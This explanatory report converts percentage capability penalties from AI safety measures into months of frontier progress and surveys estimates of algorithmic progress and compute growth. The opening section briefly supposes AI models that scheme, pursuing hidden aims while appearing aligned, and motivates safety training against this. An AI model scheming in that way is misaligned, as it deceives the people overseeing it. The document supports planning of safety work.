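# Translating percentage capability penalties into months of frontier AI progress

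## What a capability penalty is and how it becomes a length of time

A capability penalty is the performance an AI model loses, or the extra resources it needs, because of a safety measure. Researchers also call it an alignment tax or a safety tax. They usually state it as a percentage, such as a 10 percent lower test score or 100 percent more computing for training. Competing developers measure their lead or lag in months, so they have to convert the percentage into calendar time before they can weigh the penalty.

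In the typical case, a developer is a few months ahead of its rivals and has a training method that makes its next model less likely to scheme (to pursue hidden aims while appearing aligned) but also less capable. Expressing that capability penalty as a length of time shows how much of the lead the method would use up. Safety planners have leads of this size in mind. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a "Plan C" in which the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on work against misalignment. A *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a longer plan for such a company, puts the lead at one to twelve months and assumes a leadership that would slow down for several months, though with a bias towards pressing on. A penalty worth two weeks fits easily within such a lead, but one worth six months could use up all the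 time the company has available.

### Which cost, and a percentage of what

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated three costs that are all called a "tax". A performance tax is the drop in performance on some capability, from Z for the unaligned model to Z′ for the aligned one. A development tax is the effort and money spent aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

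The time-to-deployment tax is already measured in months, so it needs no conversion. Leike's team needed about nine months to align GPT-3, an early large language model, and later about three for a comparable job, because it could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect that saving to last, because more capable models would at some point need techniques for which the infrastructure did not yet exist. Development taxes do not convert well into months because most of the cost does not depend on the size of the model. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and doing the same for a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort.

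That leaves performance, the source of most of the percentages. Developers had measured this tax by how far a model's scores fell on standard benchmarks. Leike proposed measuring it in compute instead. If the aligned model needs T percent more compute while answering to get from Z′ back up to Z, the tax is T percent. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. Leike also gives the example of a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and puts its tax at 40 percent. The correct figure is 30 percent, because nine tenths of the tasks use 1 unit of compute and one tenth use 4, for an average of 1.3. This mistake is easy to make, so a ratio of total compute is safer to work with than a percentage.

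A percentage can also sound far worse than it is. Leike imagines alignment work that, untaxed, would cost 1 percent of a new system's development budget. A 1,000 percent tax on that work would raise its cost to 11 percent of the budget, which is bearable.

Leike's T percent refers to inference compute, the computing a finished model uses to produce its answers. This is a running cost, so it suited the question of whether customers would leave. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch suppliers. Whether 10 percent matters as much to a developer guarding a lead depends on the kind of race. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes competition on performance, on cost and on date. If some level of ability sets off very rapid self-improvement inside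 one company, the date decides nearly everything, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price but 100 days late loses. If AI systems take over the economy gradually, over decades, price and quality matter and the date hardly does. Measuring the penalty in months therefore suits the first case much better than the second.

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, estimated the development time that caution adds. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing, one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than one in four chance of success, and one that cuts every corner. He argued that the careful project will by default take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. That adds at least six months to a one-year project and at least two years to a project of four years or more.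 The two-year delay is well above Greenblatt's range of two to nine months. But Yudkowsky argued from analogies (space probes, secure operating systems, NASA software at a hundred times the usual cost per line) and from a list of extra work such as monitoring, longer tests and slower approvals. He didn't measure the delay, and his estimate covers a whole way of running a project, so a developer with a few months' lead can't use it to estimate the delay from a single training method.

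### From extra compute to months

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, due to better algorithms and data. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, illustrates this with a curve of capability against training compute. An innovation such as better filtering of the training data shifts the curve to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute, or the same compute yields more capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If a developer trains with five times last year's compute, on software three times as efficient, its effective compute has risen fifteenfold.

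The frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. A penalised model needs k times as much compute to match an unpenalised one, where k is the compute multiplier. If the model needs 10% more compute, k = 1.1, and if it needs double, k = 2.

Suppose the frontier stands today at effective compute E. A penalised model trained with E performs like an unpenalised one trained with E divided by k. The frontier itself stood lower in the past: m months ago it was at E divided by g^(m/12). The penalised model therefore stands where the frontier stood m months ago if

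g^(m/12) = k.

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for m gives

**months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g).**

With g = 15, ten percent more compute corresponds to ln(1.1)/ln(15) = 0.0953/2.708 = 0.0352 years, or 0.42 months (about 13 days). That is about a fifth of a two-month lead and a twentieth of a nine-month one.

The formula has a published precedent. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) modeled the performance of image classifiers as a function of their training compute and year. It calculated the doubling time of effective compute by dividing the performance gain from doubling compute by the gain from one year of better algorithms. Replacing the doubling with a factor of k, and letting g include the growth of training compute as well as software, gives the formula above. Equivalently, the months lost equal the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of k. At g = 15,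 effective compute doubles about every three months.

Fifteen is a round number, but a reasonable one. Training budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1 times a year, a figure that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) takes from earlier work, so g = 15 implies software progress of a little under four times a year. The Epoch AI post gives a higher figure for software, as a personal best guess: about ten, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Because the answer depends only on the logarithm of g, going from the low end of that interval to the high end changes the answer for ten percent more compute only from about 17 days to about 7.

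Needing ten percent more compute is slightly different from wasting ten percent of it. Waste leaves nine tenths of the compute, so k is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the answer rises from 13 days to 14. The difference is negligible at ten percent but matters a good deal at fifty percent, where k is 1.5 if the method needs fifty percent more compute and 2 if it wastes fifty percent.

### Lag, delay and penalties that come back

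The formula gives a lag, which is how many months ago the frontier was at the penalised model's current level. A developer planning ahead may care more about the delay, which is how many months later it reaches a chosen capability because of the penalty. With steady growth and a one-time penalty, the two are equal. In practice, the delay depends on what the developer can do about the shortfall. If it can keep its chips running longer, a ninety-day training run needs nine more days to supply ten percent more compute. If it can neither lengthen the run nor add chips, it has to wait for software progress, which at threefold a year takes about a month to make up the same ten percent.

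A one-off penalty lowers the level of capability once. A recurring penalty either applies again to each model or slows growth itself, and the two kinds can produce very different lags. If the method adds ten percent to the compute needed for every new model and nothing carries over between models, each model is 13 days behind and the lag never grows. If instead each model inherits the weakness of the previous one, which helped to build it, the multipliers compound. After five models k is 1.1 to the fifth power, or 1.61, and the lag is a little over two months. Leike saw this danger for AI systems that do alignment research on their own successors: the calculation holds only if the next generation's performance tax is not much higher than the current one's.

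A measure that slows growth eventually produces an even larger lag. Suppose it makes progress ten percent slower, so that the developer covers in a year what others cover in 10.8 months. Its lag is 1.2 months after one year and 2.4 months after two, and it keeps growing without limit. The delay now differs from the lag, because the developer needs 13.3 months to reach what its rivals reach in twelve, a delay of 1.3 months. Depending on what it applies to, "ten percent" can mean a single loss of 13 days, a loss of two months after five models, or a loss of more than a month every year.

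Penalties originally stated in days need the same care. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran one forecasting model in which a developer waits 60 days before using each new AI model for its own research. Superintelligence arrives 126 days later as a result, not 60 days later or 60 days times the number of models.

The kind of penalty depends on the kind of safety problem. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) separates problems that have a clean solution from problems that keep returning as the technology changes. Error-correcting codes solved the loss of signals on noisy lines, though using them slightly reduces efficiency. Computer security needs continual work because each new layer of infrastructure opens new ways in. Many problems are a mixture, requiring a large effort at the start and a smaller one indefinitely afterwards.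 The developer with the new training method therefore needs to ask whether it will still work on the model after next.

### When the penalty is a score

Often nobody has measured k, and the developer knows only how many points lower the safer model scores. In that case, the developer can calculate the lag by dividing the points lost by the points the frontier gains per month. If the best models gain 1.5 points a month on some index and the safety measure lowers the score by 3 points, the lag is two months.

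This is the same calculation in other units, provided that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If each unit of ln(effective compute) adds b points, the frontier gains b × ln(g) points a year and the penalty removes b × ln(k) points. Dividing the penalty by the annual gain cancels b and leaves ln(k) / ln(g), as before. If the relationship is not linear, b does not cancel, and the two methods give different answers for the same model.

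So the choice of scale matters. The Epoch AI post names two that could plausibly give a straight line. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. The other is the logarithm of the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50 percent success). The post warns against assuming a straight line for the score on a single benchmark. Such a score cannot pass 100 percent, so it rises quickly in the middle of the range and slowly near the top, and a loss of ten points may represent very different amounts of time depending on where in the range it occurs.

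### What has to hold

Both routes need steady growth, but growth has recently been uneven. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At double the historical rate, the 13 days shrink to between six and seven, but this is less reassuring than it seems because each day of lead then represents twice as much capability.

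The value of g may also depend on k. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of what looks like steady software progress may come from growth in training compute, since some innovations help more in larger models. If so, a safety measure that limits the scale of training also slows software progress. The developer would lose time to both the smaller scale and the slower software progress, and a formula that treats k and g as independent would capture only part of that loss.

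Both routes also treat ability as one quantity, but the leading models are stronger in some areas than others. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top of the ECI, with a score of 166, though it did not lead on software engineering. A safety measure's effects can be just as uneven. If it damaged programming but not mathematics, it would lower an average score only slightly but might do great harm to a company whose models write its research code.

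The shakiest requirement is probably that the penalty stays constant as models grow, because researchers tend to test safety methods on small models and developers want the answer for large ones. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes an encouraging earlier finding that models with fewer than about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lost capability through alignment training, while larger ones combined it with specialised skills at no loss. Cotton-Barratt, however, expects that for dangerous technologies in general, the required ratio of safety spending to capability spending starts low, rises to a peak and only later settles.

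A multiplier can change substantially with scale. Epoch AI takes an example from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares an older model design, the LSTM, with a modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 6.3 times the Transformer's compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at thirty times that scale. With g = 15, the first figure converts to about eight months and the second to more than fourteen. Both training scales are many orders of magnitude below those of frontier models.

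## How fast the computing needed for a given capability falls

The growth factor g in the conversion formula combines growth in training compute with software progress, which is by far the less certain of the two. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of software progress from 3 to 60 times a year. Many researchers instead give a halving time, the number of months it takes for the training compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. A halving time of h months equals an annual factor of 2^(12/h), so eight months means 2.8 times a year and two months means 64 times.

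### Following one level of capability

One way to estimate the rate of software progress is to pick a level of performance, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and plot those models by date and compute. The slope of the line through them is the rate.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the computing needed for a given capability fell among models released from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, and fitted a separate line for each capability level. The median slope was a 16-fold fall per year, a halving time of 2.9 months. An average weighted by Scher's judgement was about 60-fold per year,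 a halving time of two months. For the following year, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The same data give 16 or 60 depending on how one averages the lines, and some of the individual lines give implausible rates. Epoch AI points to one capability level at which the required compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. It also notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 244-million-fold over a year. The gap between the two models probably reflects differences between the companies more than a month of software progress.

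Image classifiers show the same instability. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimates that the computing needed halves every 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84 percent and every 0.67 months at 88 percent. The annual reduction therefore ranges from a factor of about 3 to nearly 250,000. The method works tolerably for thresholds that many models have passed over many years, but badly near the frontier, where few have.

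Epoch AI also estimates this rate mainly by comparing two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Epoch AI uses older GPT models to estimate how much MMLU scores rise with compute, then converts the difference in scores into a ratio of compute. By this estimate, which relies on a single benchmark, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, or about 32 to 3,100 over five years.

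### Fitting compute, date and performance together

The other approach uses all the models in a dataset, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from an established scaling law for pretraining loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a 2023 model counts as larger than a 2013 model with the same number of parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the growth rates of the two factors gives a single rate for compute.

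"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three. The estimate is now historical, since the data end in 2023, and it covers only pretraining. It also involves a good deal of extrapolation. Extended over 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold gain, but the dataset contains no observed gain of even 10,000-fold.

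Compute and software improved together during those years, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first estimated the effect of compute, using the capability scale that underlies the ECI. Within a family of models built with the same recipe, differences in capability should come from compute alone. Twelve of Meta's Llama models, from three such families, gained on average 0.168 points for each unit of ln(compute). Frontier models gained 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute would explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so software progress cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year.

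The 0.168 is the weak point. Taken separately, the first two Llama families give 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers could neither explain the difference nor find a strong reason to exclude Llama 3.1. Statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. Tracking the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9. Anson Ho is the first author of both papers and also wrote the Epoch AI post, so these figures are less independent than they may appear.

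### Training the old recipes again

Both approaches depend on models that companies trained for their own purposes, whereas an experiment can control what varies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models from scratch on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

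When Patel and Han changed both the model and the data at once, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44. They describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores, but in units of compute the gains seem to overlap heavily. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* when they tested individual changes to model design. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together cut the compute needed only 7.9-fold. Similarly, a developer that combines several safety measures should probably not multiply their separate penalties without testing the combination.

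Patel and Han's figure of 1.57 is far below Ho's figure of three. They explain the gap by saying that their models are too small to show gains that appear only at scale, that they left out improvements in running costs and in how software splits text into units, and that a different choice of recipes or benchmarks would have changed the result. They also did not test post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model.

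### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly others can reach a level of capability with less compute once some developer has reached it. A leading developer needs to know how much further the same compute will take it next year. Followers have an advantage because they can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which cannot take the leader to a level that no existing model has reached. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capability of an earlier language model with 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates normally leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excluded distilled models because this extra compute could distort the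 relationship between a model's capability and the compute of its final training run.

The right rate for the formula depends on the company's position relative to its rivals. If a leader adopts a safety measure that reduces capability, the frontier rate determines how long it takes to recover. If the measure puts a company behind a rival whose model it can query and imitate, the company may recover at closer to the catch-up rate.

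Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better training text from that of better algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that better data account for the larger part of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a million-fold gain between them, and their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Better data may help less at the frontier, however. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a very large model can still benefit from mediocre text.

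Estimates that ignore post-training understate how fast the computing requirement falls. Epoch AI cites a finding that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data on post-training compute to calculate a trend. Training aimed at particular benchmarks makes the estimates too high, because scores rise faster than useful ability. Epoch AI makes only a modest deduction for this, on the grounds that models generalise to some extent.

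Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more damaging objection. The 2024 model assumes that software quality depends only on the date, but some laboratories have better software than others and take this into account when choosing how much data to use. If laboratories with better software use more data, the regression attributes some of the software's effect to the data, and the estimate is too low. If better software lets laboratories use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulation, with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the regression returned 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

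Whitfill found a hint that the estimated rate of progress is too high. The rate is calculated by dividing by the data exponent β. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04, which would make their rate about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their 2024 paper's dataset. The factor of nine applies to the logarithm of the annual gain, so if it held for the whole estimate, the gain would fall from 2.8 times a year to 1.12. A developer that could not add compute would then need about ten months of software progress to make up a ten percent penalty, instead of about one.

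Epoch AI acknowledges that Whitfill's objection could be devastating, but its best guess is still that the computing needed falls tenfold a year (range 2 to 50), including gains from post-training. It argues that different methods, and figures from people inside the companies, all point to a severalfold fall each year, though this supports "several" better than it supports ten.

### Gains that grow with scale

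Every estimate above assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach's comparison of Transformers with LSTMs contradicts this. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold to 26-fold in the first version of the paper and from 7.9-fold to 29-fold in a revised version.

The Transformer's advantage grows with scale because its loss falls faster as training compute increases. Above a fixed floor, the Transformer's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067. To match the Transformer's loss, an LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.39, where C is now the Transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the Transformer's advantage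 by about 2.4.

Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the first version's results implied software progress of 2.23 times a year. The revised version gives about 2.1 times a year and a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, relative to an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes: the move to the Transformer, and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text (Chinchilla scaling). Both became more valuable as developers scaled up, so one-time discoveries looked like continual progress. The experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation is a long one. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25 percent in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves are made to pass through a measured point.

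Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) used the first version's figures to estimate how much software progress slows when compute stops growing. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew at its historical rate, but every 13 months when compute was held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at constant compute came from the switch to Transformers. Forethought thinks the paper may understate the effect, because it counts mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) as a constant twofold gain, while other studies find gains of 7-fold or 20-fold that keep rising with scale. Forethought expects the same pattern in post-training but found no conclusive evidence.

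*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better software helps only while there is enough compute to exploit it. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is software quality and T is training compute. The paper instead uses min(A, T) × T. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T², and further software improvements don't raise it. A safety measure that wastes 10 percent of the compute then leaves 0.9², or 81 percent, of the capability, so the loss is 19 percent, nearly twice the stated 10 percent.

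The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers does not grow, under the assumption that it is a constant factor of two. The rate of improvement over LSTMs is no use to a developer deciding about its next model, because it would never train an LSTM.

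A capability penalty measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. Suppose a safety measure needs ten percent more compute at 10^18 FLOP and also lowers the scaling exponent from 0.093 to 0.092. The compute multiplier k then grows as C^0.011. By 10^26 FLOP, roughly the scale of frontier training runs, k rises from 1.10 to 1.34, and with g = 15 the lag is 40 days instead of 13. If the exponent had risen to 0.094 instead, the penalty would have become a small gain. The statistical error on Gundlach's fitted exponents is up to 0.001, so a careful small-scale experiment could miss a change that triples the lag. Testing at several sizes helps, but mainly by catching larger changes in the exponent.

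### Byrnes's lower estimate and the replies

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further than Gundlach and argues that the familiar exponential trend is mostly an artefact. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised computing efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30 percent a year. This estimate excludes better data, longer inputs and post-training, which Byrnes considers important, so it conflicts with Epoch AI's figure of ten less than it appears to.

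Byrnes also suspects double counting in the 2025 guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Suppose a company buys more chips and finds that communication between them cuts its usable computing power from 60 to 40 percent of the theoretical maximum. If its engineers then restore the 60 percent, they may record a 1.5-fold software gain, although the growth in the company's compute already includes it. In the conversion formula, g is the product of the two trends, so counting a gain in both makes penalties look shorter than they are.

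As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance seven years later at about one six-hundredth of the original training cost. Byrnes guesses that this saving combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations needed. Together they would reduce it 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, which is close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han later measured. Both figures concern models far smaller than those at the frontier.

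One commenter replied to Byrnes that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six of the field's more than forty innovations, several of which appeared in recent Chinese models. Someone from the Gundlach team answered that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023 and that the team considers later innovations important. In response, Byrnes raised the estimate for core algorithms from 3–5 to 10. The same commenter showed that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replied that better training data, including a much larger stock of books, could explain this, as could better-tuned settings or unpublished techniques at DeepMind. Whatever the cause, the older model was more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that software quality depends only on the date.

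Another reply defended the 2024 method. After 2018 its dataset includes models of different sizes at different dates, so in principle the regression could show whether newer models do better at equal compute. The commenter conceded that the strong correlation between date and compute makes the results very noisy. Another objection was that Byrnes should count post-training as efficiency, because a small model with post-training can match a much larger one without it. This objection seems right for a developer estimating the delay a safety measure causes, because if post-training can recover lost capability, it shortens that delay.

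Byrnes does accept a roughly threefold annual fall in the cost of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions with open models falls by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The paper treats the closeness of this figure to the 2024 training figure as a sign that the two measurements agree. Byrnes attributes the falling price mainly to distillation from ever better large models. If that is right, the match with a pretraining estimate is largely a coincidence.

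### Ten percent more compute at each rate

The table converts a ten percent compute penalty into days under each of the main estimates. The fourth column assumes training compute keeps growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. The last column assumes it stays fixed, so the developer has to wait for software improvements alone to make up the penalty.

| Estimate | Models covered | Software progress per year | Days, compute growing | Days, compute fixed |
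|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small retrained models, recipes of 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 19 | 77 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, revised | Extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 16 | 47 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 14 | 33 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, with slopes from Llama | 6× | 11 | 19 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 9 | 15 |
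| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 8 | 13 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 6 | 8 |

While compute keeps growing, the disagreement over software progress changes the wait by a factor of about three, and g = 15 (software progress of 3.7 times a year) gives 13 days, near the middle of the range. With fixed compute, the factor is more than nine. The 47 days in the second row is also too low, because much of that 2.1-fold progress came from scaling up and would disappear if scaling stopped. A company that has run out of chips or money should therefore plan on the longer waits, particularly if it is already in the lead and has nobody to copy.

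## A doubled training-compute requirement

Suppose a safety method doubles the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given capability. The compute multiplier k is then 2, and the formula gives 12 × ln(2) / ln(g) months, or 8.32 / ln(g). At g = 15, the delay is 3.1 months, which is more than a two-month lead and about a third of a nine-month lead. The result varies considerably with what g includes and how the developer pays for the extra compute.

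### Which growth rate goes into the formula

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of key figures from November 2026, gives three growth rates that could be taken as the hardware part of g. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 4 to 6). The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Used alone, these rates would convert a doubling into 5.2, 9 and 21 months, respectively.

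The first rate, growth in training compute, belongs in the formula because the formula calculates how long ago the best models had half of today's effective compute. The other two rates help to explain how developers kept training compute growing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5 times a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-times annual growth in computing per dollar gives 5.2 times the compute, close to the measured 5. Growth in training compute therefore already includes the effect of cheaper chips, and multiplying it by price-performance would count that effect twice.

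The figure of 5 covers the five largest language models at any given time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses 4.1, for a wider set of notable models. With threefold software progress, using 4.1 instead of 5 changes the answer by about a week.

Chip supply matters more for the future. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed stock of chips will eventually grow at the same rate. With sales growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, chips from the last two years make up 84 percent of everything ever sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit). That total is already out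 of date, because Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Training compute can grow faster than the chip stock only while runs get longer or the leading companies take a larger share of the chips. Their share is growing now, with Anthropic's spending on compute increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, once the top companies hold so much of the world's compute that they can't grow much faster than total production. If growth in training compute then fell to 2.5-fold a year, a doubled requirement would cause a delay of 4.1 months instead of 3.1, again assuming threefold software progress a year.

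The table shows the months lost for k = 2. In each cell, g is the software progress in that row multiplied by the compute growth in that column. The second column of results is for a developer with a constant training budget, whose compute grows only because chips get cheaper.

| Software progress per year | Compute fixed | Budget fixed (1.49×) | Compute grows with chip supply (2.5×) | Compute grows at frontier rate (5×) |
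|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 3× | 7.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 10× | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 50× | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The rows for 2 and 50 are the ends of Epoch AI's 80 percent interval for software progress. Across that interval, a doubling equals 1.5 to 3.6 months of progress for a developer whose compute grows at the frontier rate, so it fits within a four-month lead almost whichever estimate of software progress is correct. For a developer that can't add compute, the range is about two months to a year.

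### Ways of paying

The table applies to a developer that spends no more compute than it would have without the safety method, and so ends up with a weaker model. The developer could instead use more compute to recover the lost capability. Developers have raised training compute in several ways. Epoch AI breaks the growth since 2018 down into more chips (1.69 times a year), longer runs (1.53 times) and faster chips (1.41 times).

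A developer can double a run's compute in almost the same time by using twice as many chips, provided that it has the chips and the work divides cleanly among them. The extra cost depends on the size of the run. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that and a chip rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 chips for ninety days and costs about $140 million. Doubling it costs another $140 million. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the extra is a little over one day's spending.

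No known data centre today is large enough to double a run at the top of the trend. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from there, they would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. On the same assumptions, such a run needs 1.6 million H100s for ninety days, slightly more than the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. Doubling it would take 3.2 million, which Meta's Hyperion could hold if it reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, as Epoch AI expects. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that learns of the penalty only when it is ready to train can't build the extra capacity in time.

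Doubling the compute for a single training run is easier to finance than it may seem. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. A method that doubled the compute for all training, including experiments, would be much harder to finance. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its total 2025 expenses of about $9.7 billion on training, so doubling its training spending would have raised the company's costs by 42 percent.

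A developer without spare chips can run the same ones for longer. This costs the same as using twice as many chips, since the number of chip-hours is the same, but a ninety-day run finishes ninety days late. That delay is close to the 3.1 months in the table only by coincidence, and a developer whose runs last six weeks would lose only six weeks. Epoch AI notes that engineers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run, so a developer can also combine the two methods. If the number of chips doubles on day 45 of a ninety-day run, the run finishes about three weeks late.

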